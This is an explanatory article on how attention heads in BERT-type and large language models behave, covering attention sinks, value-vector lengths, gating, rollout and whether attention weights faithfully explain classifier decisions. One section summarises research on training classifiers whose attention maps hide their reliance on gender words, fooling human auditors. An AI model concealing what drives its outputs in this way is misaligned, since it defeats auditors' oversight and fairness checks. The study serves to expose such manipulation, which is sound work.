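The mix of words differed between the models. For biology papers, BERT's list has the comma near the top, followed by "species", "gene", "cell" and "protein", while BioBERT's list begins with "of", "the" and "in". BioBERT classified papers slightly better, with an F1 score of 82.5 compared with 81.9 for BERT, so a list full of field terms does not indicate a better classifier.

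The researchers also looked up the words in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that records the subjects in which people use a word. They took the 100 most attended words for each field and reported the matches for 17 fields. ConceptNet linked 169 of the words BERT attended to most to the right field, but only 105 of the words that the chi-square statistic selected. The attended words were thus more typical of their fields, even if less useful for telling the fields apart.

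### Heads and human annotators

The lists from scientific papers combine 12 heads, so they can't show whether any single head picks out the important words. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) tested single heads in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, to classify whole sentences, then compared each head's attention with the words that human annotators had marked. They did not use these annotations to train the classifier. One task was to recognise sentences that express uncertainty, where the annotators had marked words such as "may" and "seems". The other two were to recognise sentences with grammatical errors in two collections of English essays.

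For each head, the researchers ranked a sentence's words by how much attention they received and scored the ranking with mean average precision. At each word that annotators had marked, this measure takes the share of words up to that point in the ranking that were marked, then averages these shares. The score is 100% if the marked words all come first, and 50% if the only two marked words come second and fourth. The researchers chose the head that scored highest on separate development data. They compared it with random scores and with LIME, which estimates each word's importance by hiding words at random, here 5,000 times per sentence, and measuring how the prediction changes.

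| Task | Random scores | Best head | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 14.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Grammatical errors, first collection | 34.0% | 48.0% | 37.9% |
| Grammatical errors, second collection | 27.0% | 40.6% | 31.4% |

The best head did very well on uncertainty, which depends on a small set of typical words. It was only moderately better than chance on grammatical errors, which can involve almost any word. In one sentence with the misspellings "shutel" and "efect", it gave 0.29 to "provide" and 0.01 to "shutel".

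Even on uncertainty, the head was better at ranking words than at deciding which ones to mark. In one sentence containing both "may" and "seems", it gave them weights of 0.17 and 0.37, higher than any other word's. But the cut-off was 0.32, so it would have marked only "seems". In a sentence with no uncertainty, it gave "shown" a weight of 0.67. Bujel and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights must sum to 1, so some words must receive weight even when none expresses uncertainty. With a cut-off, the head's F1 score on uncertainty was 25.6, compared with 57.1 for LIME.

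Bujel and colleagues needed the annotators' labels to find this head among RoBERTa's 144. The result shows that a head's attention can match human labels well, but it doesn't show how many heads do this. A good match also doesn't show that the classifier uses the head.

They also tried adding a new attention layer on top of RoBERTa and classifying from its weighted average instead of from the usual special token. On the sentence with "may" and "seems", this layer gave almost every word a score of 0.99, and its mean average precision on uncertainty was only 20.0%. By that depth, RoBERTa's layers have already spread the information across the sentence. Squaring the scores before averaging, which gives more weight to the larger ones, raised the precision to 91.2%, but the F1 score for classifying whole sentences rose only from 86.3 to 87.2. Two classifiers can therefore perform almost equally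 well with very different attention weights.

### Similar maps with different outputs

Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, studied pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning it for classification. They confirmed that attention in the last layers concentrates on full stops and commas. Nearly all the heads in those layers have similar attention maps, with a few vertical stripes at the sentence separators, so someone who looked only at the maps might conclude that the heads all do the same thing.

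The researchers therefore compared what the heads produce. For a text of 128 tokens, each head has 128 output vectors of 64 numbers, one for each token. If these are the rows of a matrix O, the context similarity matrix is

S = OOᵀ

The matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, and each entry is the dot product of two tokens' outputs. For example, if each output had only two numbers, (3, 1) and (2, 2) would score 8, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) would score 0. The researchers don't adjust for the vectors' length, so a pair can score high because its vectors point the same way or because they are long.

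Each entry of S measures how similar two tokens' outputs are, not how much one token attends to the other. Two words can score high in S without attending to each other, for example if both put most of their weight on the same comma.

By this measure, the heads differ. In a passage about airport policing, head 8 of the last layer mostly linked repeated words, including two occurrences of "airport" 108 tokens apart. Head 7 linked different words, such as "central", "government" and "act", and head 5 linked "police" with "policing". Over 20,000 texts, the linked tokens were on average fewer than 50 places apart for every head except head 8. Within a single text, most of a head's strongest pairs shared one token, which tended to differ between heads. The shared token also changes from text to text, so these heads do not consistently focus on particular words.

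Some links between repeated words are expected. Two occurrences of "airport" start from nearly the same embedding, so they tend to have similar queries and therefore similar outputs. This can't explain why head 8 links repeated words much more than other heads do. Halevi and colleagues did not train a classifier, so it remains open whether such differences help to separate categories.

### How common each kind of attention is

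Heads in BERT-type models most commonly attend to special tokens and punctuation. Pande and colleagues counted nearly three quarters of the heads as delimiter heads. The share for punctuation alone is less certain, but full stops and commas stand out in the late layers of BERT and in the lists from scientific papers.

Some heads attend to tokens by their position. Only nine of BERT's 144 heads give more than half of their attention to an adjacent token, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists ten previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. Weaker preferences for nearby words are far more common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, a language model, attend in 2,048-token passages from novels, excluding attention sinks (tokens that receive much attention but contribute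 little content). Of the remaining attention, 8.1% went to the previous token and 37.2% to tokens between 2 and 64 places back. Function words (such as "the" and "of") further back received 17.3%, and earlier occurrences of the same token only 1.5%.

Heads that clearly track grammar are rarer. *What Does BERT Look At?* lists 14 relations, and nine BERT heads have the best scores on all of them, though some of those scores are barely above the fixed-distance rule. Other heads may track the same relations less accurately, so nine may not be the full count. Pande and colleagues found more syntactic heads, but many of them are also local heads.

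None of the studies of fine-tuned encoders reports how many heads attend to topic or sentiment words. The closest figures come from *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which prompted three language models of four to eight billion parameters to classify emotions. To find heads that affect the answer, they used pairs of sentences such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten" in place of "delicious". They ran the model on the second text, replacing the output of one head at a time with that head's output from the first. If this moved the prediction towards the first text's emotion, the head was a candidate. They kept the candidates that focused most on content words in real dialogues, which left 4 heads in Gemma 3, 10 in Qwen3 and 20 in Llama 3.

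Tang and colleagues then took the 30% of content words that each head attended to most, and divided the share of emotion words in that group by their share among all content words. The selected heads averaged 1.58 in Gemma 3, 1.37 in Qwen3 and 1.38 in Llama 3. If a fifth of all content words are emotion words, a ratio of 1.58 means that they make up just under a third of the words the head attends to most. Randomly chosen heads scored between 1.06 and 1.37, so heads commonly attend slightly more to emotion words than to other content words, and the selected heads do so only moderately more strongly. The selected heads also gave about 25% of their attention to sinks in Gemma 3, 40% in Qwen3 and 60% in Llama 3.

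## Why can a head attend to a word without using it?

A head can give a word a large weight and still barely use it, because the head multiplies the weight by a vector that may be very short. Softmax also forces a head to put its weight somewhere, even when no word in the text is relevant. A sink can take most of a head's attention, as [SEP] does in the invented map for "the film is dull", where its weight is 0.61. Even when a head does use a token, the information it picks up may have come from a different word.

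### Large weights on short vectors

Suppose our invented head passes on a vector of length 0.1 from [SEP] and one of length 2.0 from "dull". Multiplying each length by its attention weight gives a contribution of about 0.06 for [SEP] and 0.45 for "dull". "Dull" therefore contributes about seven times as much to the head's output, even though [SEP] has nearly three times the weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this product as a replacement for the plain weight:

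contribution = ‖α f(x)‖

Here α is the attention weight, x is the vector at the attended token, f(x) is that vector after the OV circuit transforms it, and the double bars mean length. The researchers applied the measure to pre-trained BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from *What Does BERT Look At?*. Special tokens, full stops and commas had received remarkably large weights, but their contributions were generally small.

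Attention weights are most misleading for the tokens that get the most attention. For [SEP], weight and length tend to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.69, excluding special tokens and punctuation), while the link between rarity and attention weight is much weaker (0.28). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map doesn't show. Lists of the most attended words, such as those for scientific papers with "the" and "of" near the top, probably overstate how much these common words contribute.

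Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word matched each English one. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weight times length. This modest gain put the method ahead of one standard word-matching program (28.4%) but behind another (21.0%).

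A vector's length doesn't fully measure how much it affects the classification. A long vector may point in a direction that doesn't change the output layer's result, or another head's output may cancel it.

The same pattern occurs in a fine-tuned classifier. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. On some texts, one late head gave nearly all its weight to [SEP], full stops and commas. Their value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing to any token. On other texts, it moved some weight to ordinary words and updated only some of the tokens. These are a few examples from one head, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

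### Why the weight has to go somewhere

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head can add almost nothing only if the weights fall on tokens whose value vectors are tiny or happen to cancel out.

*What Does BERT Look At?* suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead gathered a summary of the passage for other heads to use, it should attend broadly, but it gives over 90% of its weight to itself and the other [SEP]. The study also found that from layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, a small change in that attention would have very little effect on BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the vectors at [SEP] are short, which would explain the small effect.

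In large language models, the usual sink is the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. It receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share rose to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Most attention maps from a large model used as a classifier will therefore probably look alike.

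One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, which acts as a sink. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model cannot do certain tasks of this kind without a sink. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, it can succeed only if their value vectors are close to zero. But then it cannot output their average at the trigger. As the error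 shrinks, the model must therefore put almost all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger.

For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. Ran-Milo also built a model that replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, and it solves the task without a sink. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, at least in heads that respond to a trigger.

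Barbero and colleagues argue more broadly that sinks slow the mixing of tokens' vectors. Every layer mixes these vectors, and in a deep model with a long text they could become too similar to tell apart. The researchers found that removing the beginning marker from a prompt to Gemma 7B made a one-word change (such as "greatest" to "best") spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. They also found that small models they trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those they trained on longer texts developed many.

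A sink can matter to a model even though it contributes little content. In models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of that increase may have occurred because the models had never seen text without the marker. Still, leaving special tokens out of a ranking is harmless, while deleting them from the text can make a model's predictions worse.

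### How the first token becomes a sink

In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, which makes it easy to tell apart from the rest. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer separates it from later tokens, and that a small set of neurons then makes its vector extremely long. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention the token receives both jump at around layer 2.

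Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the jump in length to a feed-forward network in that layer, which writes enormous values into a few of the vector's entries. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This leaves the vector's other entries close to zero, so the heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the text says. Training can easily adjust a head's query and key matrices to direct attention to a vector that barely changes.

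*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's key vector is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough for a high attention score. Its value vector is also unusually short, so the head passes on little from that token.

A transformer can have attention sinks without the long vector. When Sun and colleagues changed how a model rescales its vectors, the enormous values disappeared but the sinks remained. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* calls the long vector a critical precursor of the sink, which may be true of Llama 2.

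### Gated attention

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to add nothing, giving it one should make them disappear. Bondarenko and colleagues tried this in 2023 by adding a gate to each head:

sigmoid(G(x)) × softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

G is a small learned function of the token whose vector the head is updating, and the sigmoid turns its output into a gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing to that vector, whichever tokens it attends to.

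*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gates of this kind on a much larger scale. The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the largest value in the model's vectors, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
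| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gates on the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gates that ignore the text | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gates that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate that can't close barely reduces the sink, as the no-op explanation predicts. A gate that ignores the text does little better at reducing it, because a head needs to add nothing for some tokens and something for others. Gating the value vectors removes most of the enormous values but leaves much of the sink, which is more evidence that the sink can occur without them. The best gate also slightly improved the model's predictions.

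Even with gating, an attention map is an incomplete record of what a head does. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116. A head could put 0.6 of its weight on "dull" and still pass on almost nothing if its gate was nearly shut. Interpreting a gated head requires the gate value as well as the weight and the length of the vector.

Not every sink is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines image models, where the sinks are [CLS] or image patches. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero made little difference. Others had vectors of normal length and passed the same information to every position, and removing their contribution changed the model's later representations. The two kinds look identical on an attention map. Adding gates eliminated the idle sinks but produced more of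 the other kind. In BERT, the short value vectors at [SEP] suggest idle sinks, but the lengths are worth checking in any particular classifier before dismissing a sink.

### What an earlier head wrote at "a"

Sometimes a head attends to a word that seems irrelevant and does use information from it. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, in the head whose rule they couldn't work out from real texts. The words it attends from and to are mostly places, with some people and teams, but in one text it attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

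The researchers got a first clue from sentences they wrote themselves. In a list of countries followed by "Europe", the head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country that wasn't European. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each name five cities and say they are all in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

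The head's query and key matrices explain this result. In the model's residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities in other countries. A country's own cities therefore get lower scores than the foreign city.

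This seemed to have nothing to do with "a" until the researchers read the rest of the text, which described a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.

The text earlier mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian non-profit organisation. A head in an earlier layer attends from "a" to that name and writes features for Zambia into the vector at "a". When the later head computes its keys, that vector partly represents Zambia, and the head attends from "Ivory" to "a" as a place that doesn't match. A list of the words this head attends to most would have wrongly suggested that it detects articles such as "a".

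The account is incomplete. When each of the other 51 African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the median attention to "a" was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87. Luger and colleagues also found texts where the head attends between places when none is the odd one out, and they think they have isolated only part of what it does.

They found the earlier head by ranking all heads by their attention from "a" to the name. One can also look for connected heads using only the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the directions an earlier head can write to with those a later head can read from. In a two-layer model, the score for what a head's keys read was high only between the two main previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, which is the connection induction requires. A high score shows that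 the earlier head could pass information to the later one, but not that it does so in a given text.

### Tracing the mixture with attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by following the weights back to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the maps of all the heads in a layer. Because the residual stream also carries each token's old vector forward, it then mixes the averaged map W half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for every token keeping what it had:

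A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices for all the layers together. Each entry in the result is the total strength of all the routes from an input word to a final position, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

For example, a two-layer model might read a text with three tokens, [CLS], "film" and "dull". In the first layer, "film" gives 0.6 of its weight to "dull" and the rest to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.5 to "film", 0.1 to "dull" and 0.4 to itself. The half-and-half step halves the weights between different tokens, so the direct route from "dull" to [CLS] has a strength of 0.05, and the route through "film" has a strength of 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075. Rollout adds the two and gives "dull" 0.125. Most of that would have been attributed to "film" if we had looked only at the second layer's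 map.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. The [CLS] weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, while rollout had 0.71. But plain weights from the first layer did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69. Each position in that layer still holds only its own word, so this result fits the idea that mixing information between positions makes later attention maps less reliable.

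The method did far worse on a classifier, a small relative of BERT fine-tuned on the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers used gradients as the benchmark, and all three attention measures barely correlated with them: 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout, and 0.14 for a variant called attention flow. Attention flow treats weights as the capacities of pipes, so a route carries no more than its narrowest section allows.

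Rollout's simplifications may explain some of this. It ignores the lengths of the value vectors, so a weight of 0.61 on [SEP] counts in full even if the head passes on almost nothing. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and always treats attention and the old vector as equally important. Averaging the heads dilutes each one, including a head like the one that wrote "Zambia" at "a". In language models, rollout favours the start of the text unless corrected, because all later tokens can attend to the early ones. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but therefore treats its results as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change.

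*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out a further difficulty for classification, which is that rollout gives the same result whichever category is in question. In a review that calls a film "charming" but "dull", rollout could give both words a large share without showing which of them counted towards "negative".

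## Do attention weights show which words drove the decision?

If a classifier calls a review negative and its attention map highlights "dull" and "tedious", most people will find the map convincing, because they would have picked out the same words. Researchers call this plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. If the classifier relied instead on the name of a director whose films got bad reviews in the training data, the map would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also look absurd, especially when the model is wrong.

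A dispute began in 2019 over whether attention weights are faithful explanations of a classifier's decisions. Most of the experiments used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, so researchers did not have to choose among 144 attention maps.

People still read heavy attention as a sign of importance. *From Fake Focus to Real Precision* (2025) reports that existing models attend mainly to common words and overlook rarer, more relevant ones, and proposes a training method to shift weight to the relevant words. But the weight on common words may matter less than it seems, because their vectors in BERT tend to be short.

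### Very different weights, the same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on recurrent classifiers.

For the first test, they used two other measures. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.36 means the measures agree on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

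The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. Where there are two figures, each is for texts the model assigned to one of the two categories. The last column is for a simpler model in which each word's vector contains no information from the words around it.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
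| Sentences from film reviews | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Long film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| World or business news | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.76 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Attention correlates with gradients much more strongly in the model without context, where a weight on a position is a weight on one word. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and they acknowledge that no one knows exactly how high the correlation should be. But those two measures correlated with each other more strongly than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

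For the second test, they replaced only the trained network's attention weights. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held most of the weight.

Then they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.8 and 0.2 between two words gives 0.19. The search often got close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the model had attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". The alternative weights emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

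Predicting diabetes from patients' records was an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the model's answer, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, are decisive. In most reviews, the evidence is spread over many words.

### Removing weights until the answer changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that reach the attention layer by their effect on the decision, regardless of what information those vectors contain from neighbouring words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and Yahoo Answers questions by topic, using five or ten categories.

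Researchers first tested a network that attends to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences, removing one sentence at a time. Removing the most attended sentence changed the answer in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. High attention is therefore some guide to importance, but the model usually gave the same answer without its most attended sentence, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

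Next they removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention usually required fewer removals than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into their word vectors, the gradient required fewer removals than attention in over half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient required fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

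The design of the network made a large difference here too. When a recurrent network fed the attention layer, the researchers often had to remove a large share of the words before the answer changed. The answer changed much sooner when the network mixed in only the two nearest words on each side, and sooner still with no mixing at all. Without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. However, models without mixing were three to six percentage points less accurate than recurrent ones with the same single attention layer.

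### The case for the defence

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding that attention weights correlate weakly with gradients, but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. They pointed out that the attention and output layers of a trained model have adapted to each other. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights with ones that no trained model had produced, chosen separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, so their search for alternative weights was likely to succeed, because it could adjust about 179 weights per review and had to preserve only one output.

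They also argued that an explanation does not have to be unique. If several sets of attention weights lead to the same answer, the set the model used may still be a reasonable account of what it did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights on every word. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for long film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for world and business news. If a classifier works just as well with equal weights, we learn little from being able to shuffle its weights, so they dropped both news and sports topics from their later tests. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that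 Jain and Wallace's very different weights look less remarkable.

They then trained a complete adversary, a new model that had to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while attending elsewhere. It minimises

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. On long film reviews, they could push the average divergence to 0.41 with no loss in F1. At 0.69, practically the maximum, F1 was still 0.888, compared with 0.902 for the original. For diabetes, a divergence of 0.41 also cost nothing, but the maximum reduced F1 from 0.775 to about 0.64, which is worse than equal weights. So Jain and Wallace's conclusion survives the stricter test for film reviews, and only partly for diabetes.

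The most interesting result in the reply comes from testing whether the weights are useful in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from another source to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
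| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original classifier's weights were better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they pick out words that help to predict the category. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides, even though it classified long reviews with an F1 of 0.905. On anaemia, its weights stayed closer to the original's. This is good evidence that ordinary training leads a model to attend to informative words, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative in general without being what this particular network used. The adversary's weights, for example, don't show where it got the information it used to classify the reviews.

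Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. They saw no reason to stop using attention for plausible explanations, but advised caution to anyone looking for the one faithful account of a decision.

### Hiding the words a classifier uses

Adversaries need not be a thought experiment. A company could train a classifier whose attention maps hide something embarrassing. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how, by choosing a set of forbidden words and adding a penalty to the training objective:

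R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 when those words receive 90% of the weight and 0.11 when they receive 10%.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most female surgeons and most male non-surgeons from the data, which encouraged the models to use gender. Hiding words like "she" and "Mr" reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%, so the models did use them. In a second task, the researchers attached a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and treated every word of the review as forbidden, though only the review reveals the sentiment.

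This study included BERT, unlike most of the work in the dispute. The researchers blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so that the permitted words couldn't pick up forbidden information and pass it on. Only [CLS] could attend to both groups. Because an auditor might check the heads one by one, one version penalised whichever head gave the forbidden words the most weight. On film reviews, the weight in that head fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, while accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.7%. With the reviews removed, BERT's accuracy was 50.4%, about chance. On biographies, the weight fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy from 97.2% to 97.1%.

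The trick didn't always work. On the film reviews, a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, perhaps because it had too few parameters to satisfy both demands.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the smaller models got around the penalty in two ways. A recurrent network can copy information from a pronoun to its neighbours before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on pronouns to zero in a recurrent model that identifies gender, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. The same change cut accuracy to about 50% in a model without context, which can't copy information between words. That model had instead learned much longer vectors for pronouns, so a tiny weight on them was enough.

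They then showed 150 highlighted biographies to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the model was just as biased. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ordinary attention maps scored 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because the adversary tended to put all its weight on one irrelevant word. Three participants are very few, but the manipulated maps are a clear case of explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

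This experiment shows that an auditor can't treat attention maps as proof of fairness without knowing how the company trained the model. It doesn't show that ordinary maps hide important words, because such a penalty has to be added deliberately.

### For or against a category

Even if attention weights ranked words perfectly by importance, they wouldn't show whether a word supports the predicted category or counts against it, because they are never negative. Rollout has the same limitation.

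*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Yelp review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier predicts "negative", but both phrases have positive attention weights, so a reader might take "good service" as part of the reason.

To find out how often this happens, they took the word with the largest weight in each text, removed it, and calculated

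ΔC = confidence with the word − confidence without it

where confidence is the probability of the category originally predicted. If ΔC is negative, the word had been holding the prediction back, and they count a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and putting a mask token in its place.

For classifiers with one attention layer, the most attended word failed the test in 31% of Yelp reviews and 28% of news stories. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, reduced these rates to 2% and 3%. Across all the simple models and datasets, the average failure rate was 31% for attention, 24% for attention times vector length, and 43% for words chosen at random. Attention is therefore better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The test is rather strict, because a rise in confidence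 from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues also tested transformers, but only ones that answer questions about images. In these models, attention had a violation rate of 45%, barely better than chance (47%). The best method, which combines weights and gradients from all layers, had a rate of 21%.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show where the sign gets lost. They analysed a classifier with one layer of several attention heads and a linear output for two categories. The output is the average of the heads' scores, and each head's score is

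f = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + …

where α is the [CLS] token's attention weight on a word and c is what the word's value vector adds to the score for "positive". An attention map contains the αs and none of the cs.

The phrase "charming but dull film" shows the difference this makes. The numbers are invented, and the example uses one head and no special tokens for simplicity.

| Word | Attention weight α | Value for "positive" c | Contribution αc | Score if the word is deleted |
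|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.13 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| dull | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 | 0.57 |
| film | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.83 |

The score is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so the head's output is "negative". "Film" has the largest weight but contributes nothing. "Charming" and "dull" have fairly similar weights and opposite effects, and only deleting "dull" would change the answer. Deleting "film" also moves the score, from −0.5 to −0.83, because the other words then share its weight. So importance measured by deletion is not quite the same as contribution, even in a model this simple.

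Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for gradient explanations and for LIME, which hides words at random and fits a simple model to the results. For one head, the gradient with respect to a word's vector is

α[g + (c − f)u]

where g is the direction that would increase the word's value c, and u is the direction that would increase its attention score. A small change to the word can alter what it contributes or how much weight it attracts, and the gradient includes both effects. LIME also reflects both, because hiding a word removes its contribution and shifts the weights of the rest. Both methods therefore use the attention weight, together with the information about value that attention alone lacks.

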